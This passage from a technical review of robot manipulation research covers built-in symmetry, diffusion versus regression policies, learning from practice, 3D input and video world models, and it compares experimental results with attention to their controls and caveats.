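In *Equivariant diffusion policy for sample-efficient robotic manipulation*, Wang, Hart and colleagues (2026) built symmetry under rotations about the vertical axis into a diffusion policy. (Dian Wang, the lead author, also led the work on correct and incorrect symmetries.) They trained the policy on twelve tasks from MimicGen, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm stacks blocks, assembles parts or makes coffee. Their main baseline was a diffusion policy with the same core network but no built-in symmetry. The table gives average success over the twelve tasks, in percent.

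| Policy | Input | 100 demonstrations per task | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant diffusion | Point cloud | 76.5 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| Equivariant diffusion | Voxels | 63.9 | 72.6 | 77.9 |
| Equivariant diffusion | Camera images | 53.7 | 68.5 | 79.7 |
| Ordinary diffusion | Camera images | 42.0 | 57.8 | 71.4 |
| Ordinary 3D diffusion (DP3) | Point cloud | 23.9 | 35.1 | 56.8 |

With 100 demonstrations, the equivariant point-cloud policy, which uses a list of coloured points in space, did better than the ordinary image policy did with 1,000. A speaker presented this tenfold data saving at Stanford in spring 2026, according to Summify's *Stanford Robotics Seminar ENGR319*, a machine-made summary of the talk.

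The tenfold figure compares policies that differ in their input as well as in their symmetry. Comparing the two rows with camera images comes closer to isolating the effect of symmetry, and there the equivariant policy's lead with 100 demonstrations is 11.7 points instead of 34.5. Based on interpolation between the columns, the equivariant image policy would need about 300 demonstrations to match the ordinary image policy with 1,000, a roughly threefold reduction. That figure may understate the benefit of symmetry in general, because the benchmark's main camera views the table at a slant, which makes the image only approximately symmetric.

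Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the point-cloud policy one at a time. Without symmetry under shifts, success fell from 76.5% to 59.0%, and without rotation symmetry it fell to 37.2%. But they describe the version without rotation symmetry as essentially DP3 with shift symmetry added, so it may also have lost the better point-cloud encoder, which accounted for 15.7 points when tested separately. RISE, a tougher baseline, has no built-in rotation symmetry but reads point clouds through a stronger encoder. It reached 56.5% with 100 demonstrations, 20 points below the equivariant policy.

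Their first experiment on a real arm was better controlled. Both policies received the same voxels, and their encoders had about the same number of parameters. After 20 to 60 demonstrations per task, the equivariant policy succeeded in 108 of 120 trials over six tasks, such as sweeping trash and baking a bagel, and the ordinary policy succeeded in 22. In letter alignment, the equivariant policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and the ordinary one in none. All of the equivariant policy's failures at bagel baking came from the arm's joint limits, which are one way a robot's body can break a symmetry.

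In the bagel task, the demonstrations showed the oven in three positions. The researchers then turned it to eight new positions. The policy succeeded in seven and failed in the other because the arm could not reach the required pose. This is narrow transfer, because the oven was the same each time.

Symmetry helps less when objects always start in similar places. *EfficientFlow* (2025) tests an equivariant flow-matching policy on four tasks from Robomimic, an older benchmark with little variation in starting positions. With 20 demonstrations per task, it reports 62.9% average success, against 56.3% for an ordinary diffusion policy. Nearly all of the difference comes from one task, moving a can, where success rose from 67.3% to 90.7%. On the other three tasks, the two policies were within 1.5 points.

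Designers still have to choose the symmetry for each task. The policy in *Equivariant Visual-Tactile Diffusion Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), which adds touch sensing, uses the 60 rotations of an icosahedron where all rotations in space matter. Where gravity limits the symmetry to rotations about the vertical axis, it uses *C*<sub>8</sub>, a group of eight evenly spaced rotations. Geometric inputs can also miss fine detail. *SE(3)-Equivariant Diffusion Policy in Spherical Fourier Space* (2025) reports weaker results on two coffee-making tasks, perhaps because its point clouds were too coarse to show the small gap between a coffee pod and its holder.

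The claim that GATr needs 1% of the data to stack blocks comes from *Geometric Algebra Transformer* (2023), though Qualcomm makes the claim a little more strongly on its blog. In the paper, GATr trained on about 110 demonstrations, 1% of the full 11,000, and matched but did not beat two competing methods trained on all of them. The arm was simulated, and the network received the blocks' positions directly instead of finding them in a camera image.

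In another experiment in the GATr paper, the task was to predict the stress that flowing blood puts on artery walls. When the researchers first rotated every artery so that blood flowed in the same direction, an ordinary transformer did almost as well as GATr. Aligning the data this way may be a simpler way to get some of the same benefit, though the researchers expect it to fail for arteries that branch and twist. Similarly, a robot has little need for rotation symmetry if the parts it handles always arrive on a conveyor belt in the same orientation.

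### How teams count success

Many of these papers report the best score a policy reached during training. In *Pix2Act*, for example, the researchers trained for 800 epochs (passes through the data), ran 50 test episodes every 20 epochs and reported the best result. *Efficient Hybrid SE(3)-Equivariant Visuomotor Flow Policy via Spherical Harmonics for Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports its scores in a similar way.

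If a policy's true success rate stays at 60% throughout training, chance typically moves its score on 50 episodes by about 7 points in either direction, and the best of 40 independent tests will average about 75%. Successive versions of a network resemble each other, so the real inflation is probably smaller. Inflation also raises the scores of both policies in a comparison, so it cannot explain 108 successes against 22, but a five-point lead in such a table may be luck. *Skill-Adaptive Noise Scheduling for Diffusion Policies* (2026) reports that the selected version's score changed significantly when it was tested again, so the researchers switched to testing the final version on 500 episodes.

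The choice of baseline matters too, because the team that proposes a method usually also trains the baselines. *EquiBot* (2024) includes a useful one, an ordinary diffusion policy trained with data augmentation, which adds artificially varied copies of the demonstrations. If rotated copies are enough for an ordinary network to handle rotation, a special network may be unnecessary.

Most of these networks are also small and learn a single task. *Pix2Act* compares policies that do not start from a pretrained vision encoder, so its results are weak evidence about vision-language-action models that have already trained on data from the internet and many robots. Some researchers are now trying to build symmetry into such models, as in *SAVLA* (2026).

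### Symmetry with more data and more compute

The forecast depends partly on whether symmetry still helps once data and compute are plentiful. In the MimicGen results, the point-cloud policy's lead over ordinary diffusion shrank from 34.5 points with 100 demonstrations to 10.9 with 1,000. The gap between the two image policies shrank less, from 11.7 points to 8.3.

Results on individual tasks differed widely from the average. In one coffee task, ordinary diffusion rose from 44% with 100 demonstrations to 79% with 1,000, overtaking the equivariant point-cloud policy, which fell from 78% to 75%. In a threading task, both scored 59% with 1,000 demonstrations. In a three-piece assembly, the equivariant policy still led 69% to 30%. The equivariant policy gained only 5.8 points on average from ten times as many demonstrations, so something other than unfamiliar rotations probably causes most of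 its remaining failures.

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared GATr with an ordinary transformer on a physics problem. The team, which includes Cohen, is from the Qualcomm group that built GATr. Between three and ten rigid objects fall and collide in a simulator, and the network is given their positions at two moments and must predict their positions at a third. The symmetry is exact because the direction of gravity is an input and rotates with the scene.

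In the first experiment, data were practically unlimited and the researchers varied training compute *C* from 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP). The lowest error that each network could reach fitted a power law:

*L*<sub>ordinary</sub> = 1.03/*C*<sup>0.268</sup>

*L*<sub>equivariant</sub> = 0.14/*C*<sup>0.236</sup>

By these formulas, the ordinary network's error is 2.3 times the equivariant network's at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP and 1.8 times at 10<sup>19</sup>. The ordinary network's exponent of 0.268 means it needs about 13 times as much compute to halve its error. So on this problem, building in symmetry reduced error about as much as a roughly tenfold increase in compute would, even with no shortage of data. This goes against the common intuition that built-in symmetry only substitutes for examples.

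The two fitted curves would meet at around 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, after which the ordinary network would be ahead. But the fitted exponents differ by less than the margin of error, so the true curves may never meet. The experiments also stop eight orders of magnitude short of that point, and Brehmer and colleagues make no claim about what happens beyond the range they tested.

They also measured compute by counting theoretical operations. GATr splits its work into many small operations, which today's chips run inefficiently, and two models with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time. This could cancel most of the advantage until engineers write faster code for equivariant networks.

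The second experiment fixed compute at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP and varied the amount of data. GATr did far better than the plain transformer when data were scarce. The transformer caught up when it was trained for thousands of epochs on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the data. So augmentation can replace built-in symmetry as a way to save data if there is enough compute to train on the copies.

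AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 model of how proteins and other biological molecules fold and fit together, is the best-known case of a team choosing not to build symmetry into its network. Its predecessor had an equivariant module for placing atoms in space. According to Brehmer and colleagues, the AlphaFold 3 team found no benefit in equivariance and used an ordinary network with data augmentation. Evidently, a team with plenty of compute can do without built-in symmetry even on a geometric problem.

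The comparison with robots is imperfect. A program can exactly rotate a recorded molecule, or a point cloud and the recorded movements of a gripper, but it cannot easily do this with photographs from a slanted camera. The robot's arm may also be unable to make the rotated movement.

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) examines how well 410 image classifiers learn symmetry without having it fully built in. More data, larger models and better training reduced violations of symmetry by more than a change in architecture designed for that purpose. But the violations were larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on images unlike the training data. A symmetry built into the network is therefore more useful to a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen than one that holds only near the training data.

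According to Summify, the Stanford speaker cited early workshop results in which building symmetry into the network shifts robots' scaling curves, so that they learn more from each demonstration. If the robot case resembles Brehmer and colleagues' physics problem, symmetry gives a lasting head start, but the network then improves no faster than an ordinary one. A laboratory can make up for not using symmetry by spending more on compute. That weakens the forecast's claim that network design is the main thing holding robots back.

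### What diffusion contributes

Diffusion Policy, introduced in 2023, outperformed earlier imitation methods on several benchmarks. *SAVLA* describes it as the standard way for an imitation-learning policy to produce actions. Its success seemed to confirm that it matters in practice whether a policy can represent several valid ways of acting.

Diffusion policies arrived together with larger, newer networks and action chunks, and researchers had usually compared them with regression policies that used older networks. *Much Ado About Noising* removed that difference by training networks designed for diffusion in two ways on 28 benchmarks, as a flow-matching policy that refines its action over nine passes and as a regression policy that outputs it in one. Flow matching did more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks. The choice of network affected performance much more than the choice between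 regression and flow matching.

The result also held for a large pretrained policy. The team fine-tuned π<sub>0</sub>, an earlier vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, on the simulated benchmark LIBERO. Flow matching averaged 92.5% success across the benchmark's four groups of tasks, and regression averaged 90.6%.

The exceptions were tasks that need high precision. On Tool-Hang, which requires a precise insertion, flow matching succeeded 78% of the time and regression 58%. To test whether the gap arose because the robot could act in several valid ways, the researchers drew 64 actions from the flow policy for the same observation and executed their mean. If some of the actions had gone left and others right, the mean would have failed, as in the example of the box. The mean succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 80% for a single random draw.

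They also sampled actions from the flow policy in Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, at a point where going left and going right are equally good. All the samples went to the same side. This is probably because an observation consists of many numbers and a dataset holds relatively few demonstrations, so two people almost never act differently in the same recorded situation. The network can learn to go left from one position and right from another very close by, and a network trained with regression can learn this too.

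The team then built a policy with only two passes, which works as follows:

1. In the first pass, the network guesses the action from the observation.
2. In the second, it receives a slightly wrong version of the action and outputs a corrected one. During training, the input to this pass is 90% demonstrated action and 10% random noise.
3. When the robot is working, the second pass receives the network's own first guess, scaled by 0.9, with no noise at all.

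This policy has no distribution over movements, so it would do no better than regression when two movements are equally good. Yet it roughly matched flow matching across the benchmarks and averaged 92.7% on LIBERO. Versions without the second pass or without the noise did no better than regression, so the benefit seems to come from training the policy to correct a rough draft. When the researchers pushed the robot off course, the flow and two-pass policies chose actions closer to those that experts had taken nearby, though nobody has explained why.

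So diffusion helps less than is commonly believed, but it does help with insertion and assembly, where robots most need improvement. Regression also gained less than the other two methods as the networks grew. The team fine-tuned π<sub>0</sub> but did not pretrain a model of that kind from scratch, so the comparison doesn't show whether diffusion matters more in pretraining, where the data include many tasks and operators and may contain more conflicting actions.

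Other comparisons also show how much results depend on the full setup. When Wang and colleagues had policies output changes in the gripper's pose instead of absolute poses, ordinary diffusion beat a recurrent network by 33.3% to 22.9% with 100 demonstrations, but the recurrent network won by 70.3% to 63.2% with 1,000. This shows that a diffusion policy's lead can disappear as data grow, although it is not a comparison with plain regression, because the recurrent network also output a distribution over actions.

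*HumanoidMimicGen* (2026) tests policies on a simulated humanoid that has to walk and handle objects. A fine-tuned vision-language-action model succeeded 89% of the time, a flow-matching transformer 86% and a diffusion policy 51%. Flow matching and diffusion are nearly the same method, so most of the gap between the last two probably comes from other differences between the systems.

The researchers then kept this model and changed its training data, which a program had generated in simulation. Success fell from 89% to 49% when they left out small random disturbances to the robot's motion, and to 51% when every recording began with the robot in the same pose. So how the program generated the data mattered about as much as the choice between the best and worst policies. The first result fits Zhang and colleagues' advice to add small errors to the executed actions during demonstrations.

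Another alternative to diffusion is to represent actions as tokens, the units in which language models read and write. FAST, a program from 2025, compresses a chunk of actions into a short series of tokens, which the network learns to predict one after another. In Physical Intelligence's π<sub>0.6</sub> model, the large vision-language part learns by predicting FAST tokens, while the action expert learns by flow matching. Physical Intelligence prevents the action expert's errors from altering the rest of the network during training.

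### Practice after imitation

All the policies compared so far learn from demonstrations alone. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, asked how much a policy improves when it also learns from its own attempts. Where Xu and colleagues had kept π<sub>0.6</sub> frozen, Amin's team, also at Physical Intelligence, retrained the whole model with a method they call RECAP:

1. The robot attempts a task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
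2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how much time remains until the task is done. A failed attempt counts as a very long time.
3. A program uses these predictions to mark each action as positive or negative.
4. The policy trains on everything, failures included, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot is working, the mark is set to positive.

Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take another 60 seconds. If a two-second movement lowers the prediction to 50, it has saved eight seconds more than it took and is likely to get a positive mark. If the robot instead crumples the sleeve and the prediction rises to 70, the movement has lost 12 seconds and gets a negative mark. The policy can learn from this mistake without imitating it. *ExToken* (2026), which proposes a better way for such policies to explore, describes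 the same benefit and says that RECAP avoids the harder optimisation that reinforcement learning usually requires.

The team tested the policy on making espresso, assembling cardboard boxes and folding laundry. It started from a version of the same model trained on demonstrations of each task. Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour for espresso and for a varied laundry task, which the researchers scored on button-up shirts, and it cut failures roughly in half. The final policy succeeded at least about 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. That is around the success rate Rivière and Denain suggest for housework but well below the rate they suggest for warehouses, and it applies to tasks the robot had practised.

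Folding T-shirts and shorts is the cleanest case, because the robot received no human corrections. After two rounds of 300 attempts each, its output per hour rose by about half. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

Extra data alone did not produce these gains. The researchers gave the data from the T-shirts-and-shorts task to two established reinforcement learning methods, and neither improved the starting policy much. So the training method mattered a good deal, which supports the optimists' view that better methods can still bring large improvements. One caveat is that PPO, one of the two methods, is designed to learn from fresh attempts by the current policy but had to learn from stored ones here, and the team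 wrote its own version of it. The researchers also did not test what the same number of robot-hours would have achieved if people had used them to record more demonstrations.

Practice takes a lot of robot time. In each round of box assembly, the robots made 600 attempts on their own and 360 with an operator ready to step in. If every attempt had run to the ten-minute limit, one round would have taken 160 robot-hours. Output fell after the first round and reached twice its original level only after the second. Faster computers would shorten the retraining between rounds, but not the time robots need to fold the boxes or the time people need to judge the results and set up the next attempt.

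## Controlled experiments on 3D input and video prediction

The third method in the forecast is 3D scene understanding. A photograph records the direction of a mug from the camera but not its distance, so a robot with ordinary cameras must infer the distance from sizes, shadows and differences between views. Researchers have tested whether policies do better when they receive the distance directly. Some now think video prediction models will make such 3D input unnecessary.

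### Ways to give a robot 3D structure

A depth camera measures distance and stores it as a depth image, with one number per pixel. Software can turn each number into a position if it knows the camera's focal length *f*, in pixels. For a pixel *u* columns and *v* rows from the image centre, with depth *D*, the position relative to the camera is

(*uD*/*f*, *vD*/*f*, *D*).

If *f* is 600, a pixel 100 columns right of centre with a depth of 60 cm shows a point 10 cm right of the camera's axis. A point cloud is an unordered list of such positions. A pointmap keeps them in the image grid, so each position stays matched to its pixel's colour.

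Gaussian splats represent a scene as thousands of blurry coloured blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until pictures drawn from them match photographs of the scene. It can then draw the scene from new angles. Networks such as VGGT reconstruct a scene from a few ordinary photographs in a single pass, with no depth camera. One reason to want this, according to *No Need for Real 3D* (2025), is that good point clouds require expensive equipment.

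Finally, engineers can use depth in training without the finished robot needing it as input. They train the network to predict a depth image as well as the robot's action, which pushes it to learn about distance.

### Point clouds against images

*3D Diffusion Policy* (Ze, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared a diffusion policy that received camera images with DP3, a diffusion policy that received a point cloud. Over 72 simulated tasks, most with only 10 demonstrations, the image policy averaged 59.8% success and DP3 74.4%. On real-robot tasks such as wrapping plasticine and pouring, with 40 demonstrations per task, DP3 succeeded in 34 of 40 trials and the image policy in 14. DP3 also worked from three slightly different camera positions where the image policy failed, but the researchers ran only one trial at each position and had to realign the point cloud by hand.

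Much of this gain depended on how DP3 processes the points, so 3D input alone doesn't guarantee an improvement. On six of the simulated tasks, DP3 scored 78.3% and the image policy 40.7%. DP3 first deletes the points that belong to the table and the floor, and without this cropping it scored 45.3%. With PointNet, a widely used point-cloud encoder, it scored 15.7%. Giving the image policy depth as an extra image channel lowered its score to 34.7%. In Wang and colleagues' MimicGen experiments, DP3 did worse than ordinary diffusion with camera images.

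3D policies also had a reputation for being slow. Ze and colleagues listed 3D Diffuser Actor, another early policy that combined diffusion with 3D scenes, at 1.67 decisions per second. But when its developers compared it with DP3 on the same task and chip, 3D Diffuser Actor took 600 milliseconds to produce six actions, and DP3 took 581 milliseconds to produce four.

### 3D input for vision-language-action models

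These early policies learned each task from scratch. A vision-language-action model has already trained on many images and robot recordings, so it may have learned to judge distance without 3D input.

In *See like a Robot*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) added pointmaps to π<sub>0.5</sub>, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. They fine-tuned it on 80 demonstrations for each of four real tasks, recorded from eight camera positions. The model succeeded in 30 of 80 trials with images alone and in 56 of 80 with pointmaps. The largest gain was in putting a peg in a hole, from 20% to 65%. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks from the benchmark RoboCasa, average success rose from 55.1% to 61.5%.

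They also compared 3D formats on the RoboCasa tasks, using a version of the model that had no earlier robot training.

| Added to the camera images | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.6 |
| Depth | 29.6 |
| Point cloud | 31.4 |
| Depth and the direction of each pixel's line of sight | 31.7 |
| Pointmap, positions relative to the robot's base | 34.4 |
| Pointmap, positions relative to the gripper | 36.8 |

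Depth and lines of sight contain the information needed to compute the pointmap, so the 2.7-point gain from 31.7% to 34.4% comes from doing the geometry before the data reaches the network. Measuring positions relative to the gripper helps further, probably because a cup 5 cm ahead of the gripper then has the same coordinates wherever it is on the table.

Pointmaps also helped more when the camera position varied. They added 5.4 points when every demonstration used the same outside camera position, and 12.3 points when the researchers varied the position by about 10 cm and 6° along each axis. One explanation, from *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (2026), is that transformers usually label each patch of an image by its row and column, and the same row and column correspond to a different place in the room once the camera moves.

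Geometry also helps when the camera moves to a new position. In *G³VLA*'s (2026) simulated tests, adding geometry raised the success rate by 2.4 points with camera positions used in training and by 7.3 points with new ones. The researchers excluded some combinations of task and view from these results.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that adding geometric information to a robot model barely changed its success rate. They first froze GR00T-N1.5, Nvidia's vision-language-action model, and trained a small network to read depth from its internal signals. The typical error was 0.73 m, compared with 0.41 m for the geometric model VGGT. When they fed VGGT's signals into GR00T, the error fell to 0.44 m, so the combined model did contain the geometric information. Yet after fine-tuning on eight RoboCasa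 tasks, it succeeded 69.7% of the time and plain GR00T 71.7%, a difference well within chance.

By the marginal test, a lack of depth knowledge did not limit GR00T on those tasks. Depth knowledge helped more when the robot had only one camera, where VGGT raised success from 17.2% to 21.5%. It also helped significantly when the combined model first trained on all eight tasks together, which suggests that the network needs time to learn to use the new signals.

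With VGGT, a real humanoid's hand reached the object in 84% of trials, compared with 58% without it. But the robot completed the whole pick-and-place task in 25 of 90 trials with VGGT and 20 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The two studies are compatible. Lee and colleagues supplied measured distances and known camera positions, which the images do not contain, whereas VGGT works from the images GR00T already receives. Lee and colleagues also had fewer demonstrations per task and deliberately varied the cameras. 3D input also seems to help with precise placement. In *PointACT* (2026), 3D policies beat image-based ones at a real task that required locating the rim of a cup, again with limited robot data.

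### Near-perfect scores on LIBERO

Many papers on 3D input report results on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which π<sub>0</sub> scored above 90% with either flow matching or regression. Its test scenes closely resemble its training scenes. *3DThinkVLA* (2026) compares five versions of a model with different 3D components switched on or off, and all five score between 97.9% and 98.7%. With so little room for improvement, the benchmark can hardly show whether the components matter.

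*Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution about LIBERO scores. Its policy scores 98.1% with 3D prediction as an extra training task and 97.2% without it. The same network scores 86.6% when trained from random weights instead of pretrained ones. A policy can therefore do well on LIBERO using only what it learned from the benchmark's own demonstrations.

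Researchers have built harder versions of LIBERO by changing the scenes, and 3D knowledge matters more there. *GLaD* (2025) compares a model that learned from VGGT during training with UniVLA, which did not. The VGGT-trained model scores 94.1% on ordinary LIBERO, compared with 92.5% for UniVLA, but the gap widens to 81% versus 62% on one group of tasks with changed objects. In *ABot-M0* (2026), one version of the model succeeds 90% of the time under changed lighting but only 45% with a moved camera. Adding 3D information improves results with moved cameras by up to 14%. Forecasts based only on ordinary LIBERO scores would therefore overestimate how close manipulation is to being solved and underestimate how much 3D input helps.

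### Missing depth

Simulated depth images can be perfect, but real depth cameras make small errors and leave holes (pixels with no measurement), often on shiny or transparent surfaces. In *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026) studied the two problems separately. They measured a real wrist camera and found a typical error of 0.19 mm at working distance and holes covering about 16% of the image. They then reproduced these errors and holes in simulation and trained small imitation policies to pick up a cube.

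Depth with realistic errors but no holes raised success by about 10 points with each of three image encoders. Most of that gain remained when the errors were 20 times larger. When the depth had as many holes as the camera normally produces, the gain disappeared and the policies made little use of depth. Replacing it with depth from an unrelated scene lowered success by at most 2.4 points.

The cause was largely the mask, an extra input that marks missing pixels. Filling each hole with the nearest measured value restored most of the gain if the mask then marked every pixel as valid, but did not help if the mask still marked the filled pixels as missing. A policy trained on complete depth that then encountered missing pixels in use could do up to 27 points worse than one without depth. A robot trained in a clean simulator could fail in a real kitchen for this reason.

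These policies never ran on a real robot, and the simulated holes were random squares. But *PointACT* provides some real-world evidence, since closing a transparent drawer was the only task on which the 3D policies did not all beat the image-based ones, because the drawer's point cloud was noisy and incomplete. Lee and colleagues used the same model of wrist camera as Rasool and colleagues but first cleaned up its depth data with a separate neural network, which may partly explain why their real robot gained so much.

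Rasool and colleagues also ran a control that would benefit other studies of 3D input. On a cube-stacking task, perfect depth added 17.1 points, while a constant depth input, which contained no information about the scene, added 9.1. About half of the apparent benefit of depth therefore came from the extra network parts.

### Contact-Anchored Policies

In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) reduced the 3D input to a single point, the place where the gripper should touch the object. This point replaces the written instruction. They trained one policy for picking things up, one for opening doors and drawers, and one for closing them. People recorded 20,365 demonstrations, totaling 23.1 hours, in 424 places using a handheld gripper with an iPhone attached.

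The method works as follows:

1. A program finds the moment in each recording when the gripper's fingers stop closing, and marks the point between them as the contact point.
2. Using the phone's record of its own movement, the program works out where that point lay relative to the camera in every earlier frame.
3. The policy learns to imitate the demonstrator's movements from the images and the contact point.
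4. When the robot is working, a person clicks on the object in the camera image, or a vision-language model chooses the pixel. A depth measurement turns the pixel into a 3D point, and the robot's joint readings keep track of it as the arm moves.

The team tested a mobile robot on picking up 25 unfamiliar objects in five unfamiliar scenes, and it succeeded in 83% of 250 first attempts. It opened unfamiliar doors and drawers 81% of the time and closed them 96% of the time. Using a vision-language model to select the contact point made almost no difference. With up to ten retries, and a general-purpose model used to check whether each attempt had worked, the success rates rose to 90% for picking, 91% for opening and 98% for closing.

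The comparison with π<sub>0.5</sub> covered only picking, with a fixed arm and ten unfamiliar objects. The contact policy, which has 52 million parameters and is small enough to run on a phone, succeeded 81% of the time, while π<sub>0.5</sub>, which received written instructions, succeeded 25% of the time. The two systems also differed in their grippers, cameras and training data, and π<sub>0.5</sub> is built for many more tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the contact point alone.

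Cui and colleagues came closer to measuring it by removing one input at a time.

| Input | Pick (%) | Open (%) | Close (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and contact point | 83 | 81 | 96 |
| Images only | 14 | 8 | 58 |
| Contact point only | 63 | 6 | 28 |

The images-only policy received no instruction, so it had no information about which object the person wanted. A fairer test of 3D points against language would train the same network on the same recordings with written instructions, but the table doesn't include that test. The table does show that the point isn't enough for opening a drawer, where the robot has to turn its wrist to match the handle. For picking, a simple script that moved the gripper straight to the point succeeded 62% of the time, so much of the task requires no learning once something else has located the object.

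The result suggests that a good choice of input can greatly reduce the data and compute needed for a few basic skills. However, the method leaves finding the object and judging success to large general-purpose models. The robot fetched coffee beans from a cabinet in 6 of 10 attempts. Most failures happened because the judging model counted a partly open door as a success and the robot then hit the door. The method also allows only one contact point at a time, so it does not yet cover two-handed jobs such as folding a towel.

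### Sitzmann's argument and the replies

Vincent Sitzmann expects world models to skip 3D reconstruction, which he considers a hand-built part. His view extends computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods which exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject. In MIT CSAIL's profile, Sitzmann calls video models the first glimpse of a "universal simulator" that learns physics from data.

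He also says that a video model produces only pixels, which can't move a robot by themselves, and that current models have short memories. In a video model of the game Minecraft, a mountain could change shape or disappear when the player turned away and then back. A robot has to remember which cupboard holds the cups, and an explicit 3D map would solve that part of the problem.

Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) rejects the premise that 3D is hand-built, since shape and distance are physical quantities that instruments measure, as a CT scanner measures the inside of a body. Learning from 3D data may also take fewer examples. VGGT and a similar network were trained on 8 to 20 million pairs of images and point clouds, while image generators train on billions of pictures. The comparison is loose because reconstructing a scene and generating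 a picture are different tasks, and both reconstruction networks benefited from earlier training on ordinary images. Even if distance is a physical quantity, a policy might learn to infer it from video.

In *Robotic foundation models will absorb Gaussian splats, not kill them*, the blogger kevdozer1 agrees with Sitzmann about the outcome but describes a different way of reaching it. Kevdozer1 expects explicit 3D to be used in training instead of on the running robot, with the network learning to predict depth and surface shape as extra targets. Learned systems would then absorb this information and no longer need the tools that supplied it.

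Several experiments support this. In *Lift, See, Act* (2026), a compact image encoder learns from two large 3D networks during pretraining. The resulting policy does better than versions that run either 3D network on the robot, the best of which reaches 81.4%. It is also about five to thirteen times faster than the best such versions. GLaD's better results with changed objects came from the same kind of training. In *LAWM-3D* (2026), 3D targets improve a video world model, so the two approaches can be combined. But when Yang and colleagues trained GR00T to match VGGT's signals, its success rate on RoboCasa was 68.3%, no better than without the matching.

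Absorption is therefore possible but not automatic. Explicit 3D is also still useful, since giving pointmaps to a working robot produced one of the largest gains in these experiments. Sitzmann's prediction is about the long run, and none of these experiments compares 3D input with a video model trained on far more data.

### From video model to policy

Predicted video can be turned into robot movements in several ways. Sitzmann's group has a video model generate a person doing the task, such as picking up a mug, then tracks the generated hand and has the robot copy its path. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) lists others. An inverse dynamics model can infer the action that would lead from one image to the next. Or a small network can read actions from the video model's internal signals, which avoids using computation on details such as wallpaper. *World Pilot* (2026) criticizes methods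 that guide a robot with complete predicted images for using computation on such details.

A world-action model joins the two steps by predicting video and actions together. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a vision-language-action model learns only from the recorded actions, while a world-action model also learns from what the camera recorded next. If a robot pushes a cup and the cup tips over, the world-action model has to predict the tipping.

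DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia describe in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, is built on a video generator with 14 billion parameters. In simplified notation, it learns

*p*(video, actions | past) = *p*(video | past) × *p*(actions | past, video).

The first factor is a prediction of what the camera will record if the task goes well. The second is the inverse dynamics step. For untying a shoelace, the first would be a video of the loop coming loose and the second the gripper movements that loosen it. One network learns both factors by flow matching, refining a short video and a chunk of actions at the same time. After the robot carries out the chunk, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the network's memory, so errors in the predicted video do not accumulate, although the gripper can still drift off course.

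All this refinement is slow. The team made the model 38 times faster to reach about seven chunks per second, which implies that the original needed more than five seconds per chunk. *W2A* (2026) avoids this delay because it uses the video model only as a teacher during training, and the finished robot runs without it. kevdozer1 expects 3D tools to be used in much the same way.

In real-robot tests on new tasks and in new environments, DreamZero made more than twice as much progress on average as leading vision-language-action models. After further training on particular tasks, it led by 10% in unfamiliar environments. Ye and colleagues also found that 12 minutes of video of people, or 20 minutes of another robot, improved progress on unseen tasks by over 42% in relative terms, though the videos contained no record of the robot's own actions.

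This is good evidence that video pretraining helps with unfamiliar movements, where vision-language-action models are weak. But the competing models also differed in their underlying networks and pretraining data, so it isn't a controlled test of video prediction. Doubling progress is also weak evidence of reliability, since going from 20% to 40% is a doubling and a household robot would need far more. Researchers at Brown University doubt that ordinary video, at any scale, contains enough information about contact for fine manipulation. A video of someone tightening a jar lid, for instance, shows the hand turning but not how hard it grips.

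## Scaling experiments: what more data, larger models and more compute buy

Sitzmann's argument for video models, like the bet on scale that Jin describes, assumes that robot models will keep improving as laboratories add resources. Researchers test this with scaling experiments, in which they train the same kind of model several times with increasing amounts of data, parameters or compute and fit a curve to the results. In language modelling, such curves let laboratories estimate how much a larger training run would improve a model before paying for it. For robots, they can also show which resource limits performance, provided researchers vary one and hold the others fixed.

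### The formula and the data floor

A model's loss is its average prediction error on data kept out of training. The usual formula for it is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the amount of data. Researchers fit the other letters to their results. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> is the error due to a model that is too small, and *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup> is the error due to too little data.

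Training compute is roughly 6*ND* floating-point operations for one pass through the data. If a laboratory's compute grows but its dataset does not, it can enlarge the model, but this shrinks only the *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> term. As the model grows, the loss approaches a floor of *E* + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>. Suppose *E* is 0.05, the other two terms are 0.20 each, and *α* is 0.3, so the loss is 0.45. A model ten times as large lowers the loss to 0.35, and one a hundred times as large lowers it to 0.30, but no model gets below 0.25 on the same data.

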